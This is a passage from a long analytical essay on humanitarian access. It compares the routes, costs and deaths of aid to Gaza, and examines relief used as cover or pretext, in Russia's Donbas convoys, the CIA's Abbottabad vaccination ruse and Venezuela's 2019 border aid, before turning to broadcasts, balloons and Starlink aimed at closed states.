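On 18 November Israel reopened the Erez crossing in the north, but only to scan trucks, which then drove to Kerem Shalom in the south for another inspection before entering Gaza (JNS, *Israel reopens Erez Crossing to screen Gaza aid trucks*, 2026). The Board of Peace, the US-backed body that oversees the ceasefire, told the Security Council that Israeli restrictions and a lack of money had held back preparations for winter. Israeli forces controlled around two-thirds of the territory by then, according to reports collected in hrnews1's *Gaza's Winter of Tents* (2026). The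 UN called the restrictions on access to that land the main obstacle to relief (Daily Sabah, *Israeli restrictions continue to hinder Gaza aid, flood response*).

### The food two million people need

USAID estimated that 8,100 tonnes of aid would feed 450,000 people for a month, or 0.6 kilograms per person per day. At that ration, two million people need 1,200 tonnes a day. This is a low estimate, because the World Food Programme's target works out at about a kilogram per person per day.

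A relief plane carries about 10 tonnes, a quarter of the load of a 40-tonne truck, according to Dawn. Lazzarini put a truckload at twice a planeload, or about 20 tonnes (DW). At 20 tonnes per truck, the daily ration would fill 60 trucks or 120 planes. The 500 to 600 trucks that entered before the war also carried fuel, building materials and other goods the economy needed.

This arithmetic partly supports Israel's case. An estimated 1,505 tonnes of food a day entered by land between 27 July and 1 August 2025, according to Newsio's *A father criticised the use of airdrops in Gaza* (2025). In theory, that was enough for the basic ration. But it came after months of severe shortage, and crowds were emptying trucks before the food reached people too weak to compete for it. A territory can therefore have famine while its average food supply looks adequate, especially if the average covers only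 one good week.

### Airdrops

Israel agreed to new airdrops at the end of July 2025, amid international anger over hunger in Gaza (L'Orient Today, *Airdropping aid, a false solution for the humanitarian crisis in Gaza*, 2025). Bulos and Shbeir watched soldiers from six countries prepare 79 tons of food for one day's drop (*Airdrops of aid set off desperate scramble in Gaza*). That was about a twentieth of what was entering by road, and enough to feed roughly 130,000 people for a day.

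The journalist Bel Trew told KQED that Jordan was making seven or eight flights a day at up to $32,000 each. With 10 tonnes on board, that is up to $3,200 a tonne. At that rate, the flights alone would cost almost $4 million a day to feed everyone in Gaza. Lazzarini said airdrops cost at least 100 times as much as trucks. His ratio implies about $32 a tonne by road, which is plausible for a short drive but probably leaves out the cost of waiting at crossings.

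Ready-made meals make the problem worse. A pallet of 576 American military rations weighs about 1,100 pounds, according to CSIS's *Air Supplies to Gaza*, or 0.87 kilograms a meal. Two meals provide roughly a day's calories, so feeding two million people would take about 3,500 tonnes, or 350 flights, a day. CSIS still favoured the meals over sacks of flour because nobody on the ground would have to divide them up.

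Airdrops can also kill people. According to figures from Gaza's media office reported by The Intercept (2025), falling packages had struck at least 124 people and killed 23 by August 2025. One of the dead, a father named Uday, had criticised the drops five days before a pallet hit him. Other people waded into the sea to reach packages that had drifted off course.

The best argument for airdrops is that they can reach people trucks can't reach. An Atlantic Council writer who helped pack pallets pointed to northern Gaza, where damaged roads and crime kept people from distribution sites. Such conditions can justify a few flights to a cut-off district. But most of Gaza's people lived within a short drive of crossings that Israel could open, and the planes needed Israel's permission too.

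### The pier and the sea corridor

President Joe Biden announced a floating pier on 7 March 2024, and the first aid came ashore on 17 May, 71 days later. Inspectors screened the cargo in Cyprus, ships took it to a platform about five miles off Gaza, and smaller vessels carried it to the pier. Trucks then took it to the beach for the World Food Programme to collect.

*USAID's Gaza Response* (2024), a review by USAID's inspector general, describes Israel's involvement along the whole route from Cyprus to Gaza. Israel provided customs clearance in Cyprus and security on the beach. Its engineers anchored the pier because Biden had promised that no American troops would enter Gaza.

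Rough seas repeatedly damaged the pier. It worked for only 20 of the mission's 63 days, according to DoD OIG's *Management Advisory* (2024), a similar review for the US Defense Department. It delivered 8,100 tonnes, or 405 tonnes for each working day. At that rate three piers could have fed Gaza, but the average over all 63 days was 129 tonnes a day, so nine would have been needed. Looters also robbed trucks on the way from the beach, and in June the World Food Programme paused distribution because it feared for its staff.

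The pier operation cost an estimated $230 million, or about $28,000 a tonne. High-energy biscuits that the United States sent to Gaza by sea in April 2024 cost $1,600 a tonne, judging by figures from USAID OIG (2025). Even if the pier had worked on all 90 planned days, carrying a tonne would have cost about $6,300, twice as much as airdropping it. An accident during the operation killed one American service member (The Maritime Executive, *62 people were injured in failed Gaza floating pier mission last year*, 2025). Another 62 personnel were injured, though investigators could not tell how many of the injuries happened on duty, and repairs to boats and equipment cost about $31 million (Stars and Stripes, 2025).

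Some USAID staff had worried that the pier would distract from pressing Israel to open land crossings, which were already known to work better. The pier did open just after Rafah had closed, when any extra entrance was welcome. But the planners knew that it could not survive the autumn weather, and they soon found a simpler way to bring cargo from Cyprus. From June, American ships also unloaded at Ashdod, an ordinary Israeli port north of Gaza with good roads. Ashdod handled 45% of the pallets in the whole sea operation, and it could have taken aid from the start if Israel had agreed.

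Private groups had used the sea route earlier. In March 2024 a barge brought 200 tons of food from the charity World Central Kitchen to a makeshift jetty. On 1 April Israeli strikes killed seven of the charity's workers after they had unloaded another sea shipment at a warehouse.

By September 2025 only 3% of UN-registered aid, about 29 tonnes a day, was coming through Cyprus. Like the loads from Egypt and Jordan, that aid went to land crossings under Israeli control, so the sea route no longer bypassed them.

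| Route | Typical load | Needed for 1,200 tonnes a day | Cost of carrying a tonne | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 20 tonnes a truck | 60 trucks | Perhaps $32 | 514 people seeking food along convoy routes, 27 May to 31 July 2025 |
| Airdrop | 10 tonnes a flight | 120 flights | $3,200 | 23 people hit by packages, by August 2025 |
| Floating pier | 405 tonnes a working day | 3 piers working every day | $28,000 | 1 American service member |
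| Cyprus, then land crossings | 29 tonnes a day in September 2025 | 41 times that traffic | No figure | 7 workers after an earlier sea delivery |

UN human rights monitors reported the deaths along convoy routes. These deaths are a stronger argument against how aid was entering in those months, on few trucks and with soldiers nearby, than against using trucks. Roads were still by far the cheapest route and the only one that had ever supplied the whole population.

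### Flotillas and the law of blockade

Unlike those using other routes, the organisers of activist flotillas refused to ask for Israel's permission. Israel declared a naval blockade of Gaza in January 2009. In May 2010 its commandos boarded six ships in international waters and killed nine passengers, and a tenth died later of his wounds. In 2024 activists planned to bring 5,500 tonnes of aid from Turkey, enough for two million people for four or five days, but Guinea-Bissau withdrew its flag from the ships and they did not sail.

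The boats that sailed in 2025 were much smaller and carried mostly symbolic loads. Israel seized the *Madleen* in June, the *Handala* in July and more than 40 boats of the Global Sumud Flotilla in early October, and none of them landed any food.

A lawful blockade allows a country at war to stop every ship bound for an enemy coast, even on the high seas. Under the San Remo Manual, a 1994 experts' restatement of the law of naval war, a blockade is unlawful if its only purpose is to starve civilians or if the harm to them is excessive compared with the military advantage. If civilians are short of food, the blockading side must let food through, but it may search the shipments.

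Two UN inquiries into the 2010 raid reached opposite conclusions about the blockade. A panel chaired by Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand, called it a legitimate way to keep weapons out, though it thought the commandos had used excessive force. A mission for the UN Human Rights Council called the blockade unlawful because of the harm to civilians. They differed largely because Palmer's panel considered the sea closure separately from the land restrictions, while the Human Rights Council's mission treated them as one policy. Gaza had no port for large cargo ships, so closing the sea alone kept out little food.

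Palmer's approach is reasonable when enough food comes in by land. It was very hard to defend between March and May 2025, when Israel had shut the land crossings too. Opponents of the blockade add that an occupier cannot use a blockade to escape its duty to supply the people under its control.

Even so, the duty to let food through does not give every boat a right to land. Israel offered to inspect flotilla cargo at Ashdod and send it on by road, which the rules on blockade and occupation both allow. The activists refused because they wanted to challenge Israel's control as well as deliver food. The offer was adequate only if the cargo would then enter Gaza.

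### The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation

On 27 May 2025 Israel launched a new aid system through the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF), a private organisation with American backing. It had four distribution sites, mostly in the far south, whereas aid groups had previously used around 600, according to DW. American contractors guarded the GHF's sites, with Israeli troops nearby. People walked there through areas under military control, and those who arrived first generally took the boxes of aid.

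The design was meant to stop Hamas from taking food on the way. Guarded convoys to a few sites probably made looting on the road harder. But the foundation did not reliably check who collected the boxes, so it could not know whether Hamas members were taking or buying them afterwards. The system also favoured people strong enough to walk a long way and carry a heavy box home. The UN and major aid agencies refused to take part, saying the system broke humanitarian principles and endangered people.

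By the end of July 2025, at least 1,373 people had died while seeking food since the foundation's launch, 859 of them near its sites, according to the UN human rights office. The office said Israeli forces had continued to attack along convoy routes and near the sites despite announcing daily pauses in the fighting (Global Issues' *Gaza* (2025)). By early September, OCHA had counted more than 2,100 such deaths. One passage of the International Court of Justice's opinion places all of them at or near the foundation's sites, but OCHA's figure also includes people killed along convoy routes.

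Israel told the International Court of Justice that these were "exceptional and unfortunate incidents", that it had changed its operations in response, and that its troops were allowed to fire near aid sites only at a clear and immediate threat to life. It blamed Hamas for deliberately disrupting distribution and the UN for refusing to cooperate. The UN's refusal may well have left the foundation with fewer sites and less experience. But hundreds of deaths within weeks showed that bringing hungry crowds close to soldiers was dangerous, whatever the rules on opening fire.

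The foundation closed its sites around the time of the October ceasefire and on 24 November 2025 announced that it was ending its work. It said it had provided more than 187 million meals. If so, it supplied Gaza's roughly two million people with about two-thirds of a meal each per day over four and a half months, or about a month's food in total. This was a substantial amount, but it was not a replacement for the UN's system.

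### Aid contractors after Gaza

The debate about private relief continued after the foundation closed. Fogbow, a small American company run largely by former soldiers and officials, had helped to plan the sea route to Gaza. In 2025 it dropped food in South Sudan for that country's government, which was fighting a war. Fogbow's chief executive, Brook Jerue, said on The New Humanitarian's podcast *Rethinking Humanitarianism* (2026) that the company followed the same principles as everyone else, and complained of being attacked as an outsider for helping people "on the cusp of starving to death".

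Beatrice Lindstrom, a human rights lawyer at Harvard who co-wrote a policy brief on such companies, distinguished Fogbow from the GHF but thought they shared some worrying features, such as commercial incentives and close ties to governments at war. She also described a "grey zone of accountability", in which neither the people receiving aid nor the taxpayers funding it can tell who makes the decisions. She blamed the trend partly on deep cuts to established aid organisations and on American policy, and accepted that traditional NGOs are also not accountable enough to the people they serve.

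Profit alone is a weak objection, since the UN has long paid private companies for trucks, planes and ships. The risk is greater when a government at war hires the contractor and decides which towns get food. Jerue's claim that Fogbow follows humanitarian principles would be easier to check if the company published its contracts and said who chose each drop site.

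## Telling relief from a pretext

Governments that turn relief away often claim that it hides weapons, soldiers or spies. The claim is convenient and sometimes invented. But states have used relief for other ends, and a government that feels threatened can cite those cases when it closes a border.

### Russia's white trucks

In August 2014 Ukraine's army was closing in on Luhansk, an eastern city held by Russian-backed separatists. Russia announced it would send aid, and on 12 August about 280 vehicles left the Moscow region. They were military trucks repainted from khaki to white, according to *Russian Aid Convoy Set to Enter Ukraine* (2014).

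The need in Luhansk was real, and the ICRC was willing to help. The Moscow Times (2014) reported that the ICRC's conditions were the agreement of all sides, security guarantees and no armed escort. The ICRC also wanted a detailed inventory. On the day the trucks left, the ICRC (2014) said it still did not know precisely how large the convoy was or what was in it.

ECFR's *Russia’s convoy to East Ukraine* notes that Ukraine's president, Petro Poroshenko, had agreed to let the convoy in. *Deliberate delays in humanitarian aid delivery to south-east Ukraine intolerable*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, describes the agreed procedure. Russian and Ukrainian customs officers would examine and seal each truck before it crossed the border, and a Red Cross official would travel with it.

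The trucks reached the border region on 14 August. That night two British reporters saw about 23 Russian armoured personnel carriers enter Ukraine on a dirt road through a gap in a barbed-wire fence, according to RFE/RL's *Reports*. The carriers were not part of the aid convoy. The Moscow Times' *Russian Border Guards Deny Military Vehicles Entered Ukraine* (2014) reported that Russia's border guards denied any had crossed.

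A week of talks about inspection followed. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which both countries belonged to, had observers at the Russian checkpoint, but they could only count vehicles and had no mandate to verify cargo. According to the OSCE's *Spot report UPDATE* (2014), Russian and Ukrainian officers checked 37 vehicles under Red Cross supervision on the afternoon and evening of 21 August. The next day 227 vehicles drove towards Ukraine over about four hours, so 190 of them had not been jointly inspected.

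No Red Cross staff escorted the Russian aid convoy into Ukraine. The ICRC's spokeswoman said the organization had not received "sufficient security guarantees" after its team in Luhansk reported heavy shelling overnight (The Financial Express, *Red Cross says not escorting Russian aid convoy into Ukraine*, 2014).

Russia's Foreign Ministry said that all excuses for delay "have been exhausted" and that Russia had "decided to begin acting", according to Interfax's *Aid convoy to move in direction of Lugansk at Moscow’s decision* (2014). The ministry did not claim that Ukraine had approved the departure. Kelin (2014), Russia's ambassador to the OSCE, gave a fuller defence in *Statement by Mr. Andrey Kelin, Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, arguing that Ukraine had consented in writing on 12 August, that 58 Ukrainian officials were present when the convoy crossed, and that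 anyone, including journalists, could see that the trucks held only aid.

His point about consent fails because Ukraine had agreed to a convoy that its officers would inspect. His point about the officials conflicts with the account of the OSCE (2014), whose observers reported that no Ukrainian officers were in the checkpoint area that morning, though some were next door in their camp, filming the departure. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Ukraine said that Russian forces had blocked the officers.

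Russia had a better case about the delay. According to Kelin, Luhansk had been without running water for about two weeks, and at the pace of 21 August the remaining inspections would have taken another five days. That was a good reason to open more inspection lanes or to send the 37 cleared vehicles first, but it does not explain why Russia sent the other 190 without a search.

### What went in and what came out

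All 227 vehicles were back in Russia by the afternoon of 23 August. The OSCE observers reported that the cargo trucks returned with their tailgates open and that Russian officials checked them quickly. An Associated Press reporter on the Ukrainian side looked inside about 40 trailers and found them empty, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Humanitarian Aid Convoy Returns From War-Torn East Ukraine* (2014).

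Journalists following the convoy had heard rattling, which suggested that many trucks were partly empty on the way in. Half-full trucks were consistent with the cargo Russia had declared, almost 2,000 tons or about seven tons a truck, but they would also have left room to carry something out.

On 23 August the spokesman for Ukraine's security council said that Russians were loading the trucks with machinery from a Luhansk cartridge factory and a plant that made military sensors. Two days later he reported that Ukrainian border guards and customs officers had seen no such equipment on the returning trucks, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian border guards and customs officers found no equipment from Luhansk plants*. His correction deserves some weight because it weakened Ukraine's case.

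The convoys continued for seven years. The second, in September 2014, had 216 vehicles, and neither Ukraine nor the Red Cross inspected any of them, according to the OSCE's *Russian convoy of 216 vehicles entered Ukraine* (2014). The ICRC said it had been ready to escort this convoy too but had received no joint decision from Moscow and Kyiv, according to Interfax's *Red Cross says it didn't escort 2nd Russian humanitarian convoy for Ukraine* (2014). UNIAN reported that seven of the ten vehicles in one later convoy carried fuel, which has both civilian and military uses, and that Ukrainian customs officers had to watch from behind a fence. The hundredth convoy, in August 2021, had only three cargo trucks and an escort car. Ukrainian officers could look at the trucks from outside but did not enter the cargo space, according to the OSCE.

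Whether the convoys carried weapons is still uncertain. The head of the Russian Red Cross's Moscow office said they "most likely" had, according to the Kyiv Post. Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Death and destruction brought to Donbas by Russian ‘humanitarian convoy’* describes a video in which fighters unload long crates from what appears to be one of the convoys. Neither the remark nor the video is strong evidence. Euromaidan Press, which strongly supports Ukraine, reported fuel, combat helmets and separatist flags among the cargo but conceded it had no conclusive evidence of weapons.

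Russia had other ways to send weapons. *OSCE Records Military Trucks Moving Through Russian-Ukrainian Border in Donbas*, from Hromadske, shows 2018 drone footage of military trucks crossing the border at night on a dirt track, far from any checkpoint. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ECtHR will hear Dutch case against Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had armed the separatists "on a significant scale" and deployed its own troops in large numbers by August 2014 at the latest. Ukraine was therefore right to distrust Russia, even if every white aid truck carried only food and water.

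In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights also drew inferences from the limited access that Russia had given independent monitors. By the same reasoning, a sender that keeps inspectors away from its aid convoy has little ground to complain when others suspect the cargo.

The convoy may also have been useful to Russia without any hidden cargo. While the trucks were still waiting, Rácz (2014) warned in *Putin’s Humanitarian Convoy and the Road to Ukraine* that Moscow might use them to establish a legitimate-looking presence in eastern Ukraine and so block Kyiv's offensive. Ukraine's army could hardly have shelled a road full of white trucks, whatever they carried. Russia's Foreign Ministry was demanding that Ukraine stop its military operation so that the aid could be distributed safely.

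### The vaccination ruse in Pakistan

In early 2011 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) suspected that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, a garrison town in northern Pakistan. It wanted to compare DNA from the children in the compound with that of bin Laden's relatives, so it recruited Shakil Afridi, a senior government doctor, to organise a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the town.

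The vaccine was genuine, but a child needs three doses. Afridi's team gave the first dose in a poor part of town in March. The Guardian, which exposed the operation that July, reported that in April the team moved to the suburb where the compound stood instead of returning with the second dose. The ruse apparently produced no DNA from the compound, where American commandos killed bin Laden on 2 May.

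Pakistan arrested Afridi three weeks later. A tribal court sentenced him to 33 years in prison in 2012, officially for helping a militant group rather than for working with the CIA. The authorities later cut the sentence to 23 years. Pakistan also ordered the foreign staff of Save the Children to leave, after reports that Afridi had told investigators the charity introduced him to the CIA. Save the Children denied the claim.

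In June 2012 a Taliban commander banned polio vaccination in North Waziristan, a tribal district on the Afghan border, and cited both the spying and American drone strikes. That December gunmen killed nine vaccination workers in three days, most of them women, and the UN suspended its part in the campaign. Attackers killed dozens more in the following years. The ruse gave the Taliban a real case of spying to cite, but it was not the sole cause, because they had been campaigning against vaccines since the early 2000s.

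The number of polio cases in Pakistan is a poor measure of the damage because many things affect it, including earlier vaccination drives and where families fled to escape fighting. It fell from 198 in 2011 to 58 in 2012, then rose to 306 in 2014.

### How far vaccination fell

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, looked at vaccination rates instead. They used the Pakistan Social and Living Standards Measurement, a large household survey, to compare children born before and after the July 2011 disclosure. They also compared districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they explain that they expected parents in districts with more support for such groups to be more likely to believe the Taliban's claims about vaccines.

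Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose that 60% of infants in each of two districts receive a vaccine before the news breaks. Afterwards the rate is 62% in the district where Islamist parties are weak and 44% in the one where they are strong. The estimated effect is the gap of 18 points, or 30% of the original rate. The first district shows roughly what would have happened without the news, so a general improvement in health services does not distort the result.

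With the real data, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann estimated that vaccination rates fell 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to those at the 10th. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated a fall of 12% to 20% for each standard deviation of support, a measure of how widely districts differ (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann). The two results agree if districts at the 90th and 10th percentiles were about two standard deviations apart. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that vaccination rates fell more for girls than for boys.

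These effects are large, but the 39% figure describes how far vaccination in some districts fell behind others, not the decline in Pakistan as a whole. If the news also put off parents in districts with few Islamist voters, the estimate misses that part of the damage. The survey also left out the tribal areas, where the Taliban's ban was in force and polio was hardest to control.

The method assumes that the two kinds of district would otherwise have followed similar paths. That may not hold if a flood, an army offensive or threats against clinics mostly affected districts with strong Islamist parties. The estimate also cannot separate the effect of the CIA's operation from that of the Taliban's use of it. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann conclude that groups with a motive to spread mistrust can magnify such events. The distinction hardly matters for an agency planning a similar ruse, since it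 should expect its enemies to publicise what it did.

In January 2013 the deans of 12 American public health schools protested to President Barack Obama. His counter-terrorism adviser, Lisa Monaco, replied in May 2014 that the CIA's director had ordered the agency in August 2013 to make no operational use of vaccination programmes or their workers. The agency would also not seek or exploit DNA obtained through the programmes. The promise applies worldwide but covers only vaccination. A later director could withdraw it, and outsiders have no way to check that the CIA is keeping it.

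### Aid at Venezuela's border

In January 2019 Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's National Assembly, declared himself interim president. He argued that Nicolás Maduro had won re-election by fraud. The United States and about 50 other countries recognised Guaidó, but Maduro kept control of the army, the border posts and Venezuela's seat at the UN.

Food and medicine were desperately short, and millions of people had left Venezuela. The United States flew supplies, some of them in military cargo planes, to the Colombian border city of Cúcuta. Guaidó announced that volunteers would bring the aid across on 23 February and called on soldiers to disobey Maduro and let it through. Maduro denied that there was a humanitarian crisis and called the operation a cover for intervention.

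The UN and the Red Cross did not join the convoys. The UN's spokesman said humanitarian action had to be independent of political and military objectives. The ICRC's head in Colombia said his organisation would not take part in "what is, for us, not humanitarian aid". The agencies already working in Venezuela were also concerned that Maduro's officials could expel them for taking part.

On the day, Venezuelan forces stopped the trucks with tear gas and rubber bullets. Security forces killed several people near the Brazilian border. Some of the aid burned on a bridge from Colombia. American officials blamed Maduro's forces, but video examined by the New York Times suggests a protester's petrol bomb started the fire by accident. Hundreds of soldiers deserted over the following days, far too few to bring Maduro down.

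Guaidó's supporters had a serious argument that, if he was the lawful president, the host government had consented and Maduro was a usurper keeping medicine from the sick. In other wars, UN agencies had deferred to recognised governments that did not control the border. But the UN still dealt with Maduro's government as Venezuela's, so its agencies could not treat Guaidó's permission as the state's without choosing between the two men. Recognition by 50 governments, most of which wanted Maduro gone, was a poor basis for a relief operation that claimed to be neutral.

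The record of the aid also supports the critics. USAID's inspector general reported in 2021 that American foreign policy had partly determined where the supplies went. Only 8 of 368 tonnes reached Venezuela, and the rest went to people in Colombia or to Somalia. The shipments included food for malnourished children, although USAID's specialists had not found enough malnutrition to justify sending it. In the same weeks the United States, which had initially pledged $20 million in aid, imposed oil sanctions that its national security adviser, John Bolton, expected to cost Maduro's government $11 billion in exports over a year.

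At the end of March the IFRC announced that it could start relief for 650,000 people inside the country, and its first shipment landed in April with Maduro's agreement. The opposition credited the pressure at the border. That pressure may have helped, since Maduro had long denied that his country needed such aid, but a nationwide power cut in March had also made the denial harder to keep up. The IFRC, which both sides could accept, delivered 24 tonnes in its first flight, three times as much as the American stockpile ever delivered.

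### Six checks and what they miss

The Abbottabad vaccine worked, the food in Cúcuta was edible, and the white trucks probably did bring supplies to Luhansk. Because real aid can also serve as a pretext, a host government has to examine who is sending the relief and how it will travel, as well as what it contains.

| Check | Donbas, August 2014 | Abbottabad, 2011 | Venezuela, February 2019 | Pretext it would miss |
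|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open manifest | Russia supplied a list, but nobody compared it with most of the trucks | Passed, because the vaccine was real | Passed, because the donors displayed the goods | Real goods sent for another purpose |
| Third-party inspection | Failed for 190 of 227 vehicles | A search would have found only medical supplies | No neutral inspection agreed | Spying by the people who deliver the goods |
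| Route based on need | Passed, because Luhansk lacked water and medicine | Failed when the team left the poor district | Doubtful, because policy influenced where goods went | Aid to hungry people that also shields an army |
| Neutral carrier | Failed, because Russia used its own trucks | Seemed to pass, because local health workers gave the vaccine | Failed, because the UN and Red Cross refused | A trusted doctor whom spies have recruited |
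| No sender who is party to the war | Failed | The sender was secret | No war, but the sender wanted a new president | A hidden sponsor, or a state that seeks a change of government without fighting |
| Control of what leaves | Passed, as far as witnesses could see | Failed, because the aim was to take DNA out | Not tested, because the trucks were stopped | Fuel or weapons that stay behind |

Inspection and a neutral carrier would have dealt with most of Ukraine's worries about cargo. The UN had begun running such a system for trucks into Syria a few weeks earlier, with its Monitoring Mechanism checking the cargo. In Abbottabad, both would have been nearly useless, because inspectors who opened a cool box would have found vaccine. The best clues were the missing second dose and the team's interest in one household. A health official might have uncovered the operation by asking why the team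 had changed districts and who was keeping the used needles.

Senders often announce political aims that inspectors could not discover by searching the cargo. Russia wanted Ukraine to stop its offensive, and Guaidó wanted soldiers to change sides. A government can reasonably ask a sender to drop such demands and hand the goods to a neutral agency. If the sender refuses, the demands probably matter to it at least as much as the aid.

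A failed check justifies suspicion and a closer search, but it does not prove a pretext. The French doctors who walked into Afghanistan in the 1980s were carrying medicine, though they filed no manifests in Kabul. A state at war may also send food to its enemy's civilians purely as relief. And a government that wants to keep relief out can use any of these checks to delay it, by demanding one more list or sending too few customs officers. The host government should therefore say at the start which checks it requires and how long they will take. If a convoy passes them, the government can reasonably refuse it only if it names a specific danger that remains.

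## Sending information into closed states

Some governments keep out foreign news and films as well as food, and outsiders sometimes send all three in without permission. Foreign radio stations broadcast to North Korea, and activists float leaflets and memory sticks over its border. Iranians use smuggled dishes to connect to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

The comparison with food works best when information keeps people alive, as a cyclone warning does. Medics and aid organisations in Myanmar have used Starlink when the junta cut the internet, according to Newsmax's *Iranians Tap Musk's Starlink to Skirt Internet Blackout* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The comparison is weaker for political news and television dramas. Demand for foreign news is much harder to judge from outside than hunger, which aid workers can measure by weighing children. People will also always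 disagree about whether a news bulletin is impartial, while an inspector can confirm that a sack contains flour. Receiving foreign media can lead to prison, which is seldom true of eating food aid. On the other hand, many people can copy the same film, so a soldier who confiscates one copy does little to stop others from watching it.

### The right to receive and the power to license

The relief articles in the law of war cover supplies that people need to survive, so the case for sending news rests on human rights law. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict this freedom only by law, and only as far as necessary for purposes such as national security or public order. Iran and North Korea have joined the treaty. China signed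 it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

A government could hardly show that it needed to ban every foreign film or cut off a whole country's internet for months. But each government's duties under the treaty are to the people under its own authority. As with food, people's right to receive information does not by itself entitle a foreign state or company to deliver it.

States also have the right to regulate telecommunications on their territory, and the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio frequencies, recognises this right. Under rule 18.1 of the ITU's Radio Regulations, nobody may operate a transmitting station without a licence from the government concerned. The rule does not apply to ordinary radios, which only receive, but a Starlink terminal also transmits, so it needs a licence in every country where it is used.

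Jamming means transmitting noise on a broadcaster's frequency. The ITU's constitution forbids harmful interference with other states' stations, but the ITU can do little more than urge governments to stop it. Britain had complained of interference on a shortwave frequency that the BBC uses. According to the ITU's *Summary of Decisions of 102nd Meeting of the RRB* (2026), China reported at the June and July meeting that it heard only the BBC on that frequency, and Britain had checked daily since 26 March and also found no interference. The decision gives no cause for the earlier interference.

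### Shortwave radio

Shortwave radio signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and can travel thousands of kilometres. A cheap radio can pick them up, and it keeps no record of who listened. Jamming works best near the jamming transmitter, so Soviet jamming was less effective in the countryside than in big cities. North Korea also fixes its people's radios to state stations, so they have to alter a radio or buy a smuggled one to hear foreign broadcasts.

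In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered deep cuts to the US Agency for Global Media, which funds Voice of America and Radio Free Asia. Voice of America put nearly all its staff on leave and stopped most of its broadcasts. In April a federal judge ordered the government to restore it, but an appeals court suspended much of that order. Radio Free Asia stopped producing news at the end of October.

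South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, switched off the loudspeakers on the border in June 2025, and the country's intelligence service closed its radio stations aimed at the North in July. Martyn Williams, who follows North Korean media for 38 North, estimated that foreign radio broadcasting to North Korea had fallen by about 80%. Listeners there probably lost more from these decisions than from any recent increase in jamming.

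### Memory sticks and balloons

Films and dramas reach North Koreans mainly on memory sticks and cards that traders smuggle in from China. Activists in South Korea also send them by balloon, along with leaflets and dollar bills. Balloons land where the wind carries them, and some come down in the sea or in the South.

A law North Korea passed in December 2020 reportedly punishes watching South Korean programmes with up to 15 years of forced labour, and distributing them on a large scale with death. In 2024 South Korea's unification ministry published a defector's account of the public execution of a 22-year-old man who had listened to 70 South Korean songs, watched three films and shared them. Nobody outside the country can check that account, but it is consistent with the law.

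Sending material by balloon can endanger people who did not choose to receive it. A farmer who finds a memory stick in his field may come under suspicion even if he hands it in, whereas someone who buys a film from a trader has chosen to take the risk.

Launches can also endanger people far from where the balloon lands. Kim (2026) reports in *Nonprofit fined after defector data found in balloon launched toward North Korea* that South Korea's privacy regulator fined an organisation 7 million won ($5,412) because an employee's balloon had carried the personal data of 131 defectors. Such data could expose defectors' relatives to punishment if North Korean authorities obtained it.

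### South Korea's leaflet law

South Koreans near the border bear much of the risk of retaliation, although most of them neither send nor receive the material. In October 2014 North Korean troops shot at balloons, and some bullets landed in Yeoncheon, a border county. In June 2020, after denouncing leaflets from a defector group, North Korea blew up the two countries' liaison office.

That December President Moon Jae-in's party banned leaflet launches by adding a clause to the law on inter-Korean relations (Asia Business Daily's *Unconstitutional 'Anti-North Korea Leaflet Law'*). Offenders faced up to three years in prison or a fine of about $22,000, according to VOA.

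The Constitutional Court struck the clause down on 26 September 2023 by seven votes to two, holding that it restricted free speech excessively. According to JURIST's *South Korea court overturns North Korea leaflet ban* (2023), the two dissenters argued that the clause limited only how people could express an opinion, since activists could still hold press conferences or meet defectors. They also doubted that a milder rule would protect border residents' lives.

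The dissenters had reason to worry. North Korea answered the ruling by threatening a "fire shower", as Daum's *North threatens 'fire shower' after South's top court overturns leaflet ban* reports. In 2024 it responded to leaflets by sending balloons full of rubbish, which started fires around Seoul. It also responded to the South's loudspeakers by playing loud, eerie noises across the border for months. That October, farmers in the border city of Paju used their tractors to block a planned leaflet launch. The noises stopped within a day or so of Lee switching off the South's loudspeakers, so his decision benefited border residents, though not North Korean radio listeners.

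Parliament has since restored part of the ban through other legislation. In late 2025 it amended the Aviation Safety Act to prohibit balloon launches in no-fly zones near the border, with a maximum penalty of one year in prison or a fine of 10 million won. In May 2026 it set the same penalty for unauthorised drone flights in no-fly zones, according to Dong-Ilbo's *South Korea tightens drone and draft evasion laws* (2026).

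A separate change to the law on police duties, which took effect on 1 July 2026, lets officers stop a launch in an urgent situation that threatens people's lives or property. Under the guidelines described in Herald Business' *Police to receive monthly North Korea threat assessments before intercepting leaflet launches*, ministries and the intelligence service send the police assessments of the North, a police committee weighs them, and officers at the scene make the final decision. Officers should first block the equipment, but they may also grab or briefly detain activists. No launches had been reported since the change took effect.

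The police law is probably easier to defend in court than the 2020 ban, because the Constitutional Court had named police intervention as a less restrictive way to protect the public. But the guidelines also include a launch's effect on relations with the North as a factor, and the committee considers whether it would raise tensions. North Korea can raise tensions whenever it likes, so officers who give these factors a lot of weight could end up enforcing almost a blanket ban. Their interventions would be easier to defend if they acted only when the North had made a specific threat or had recently retaliated.

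### Iran's complaint about Starlink

Iran objects that Starlink transmits from Iranian territory without a licence. In 2023 it asked the ITU's Radio Regulations Board to make Norway stop these transmissions, because Norway had registered much of the Starlink system with the ITU. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* records what followed over ten meetings.

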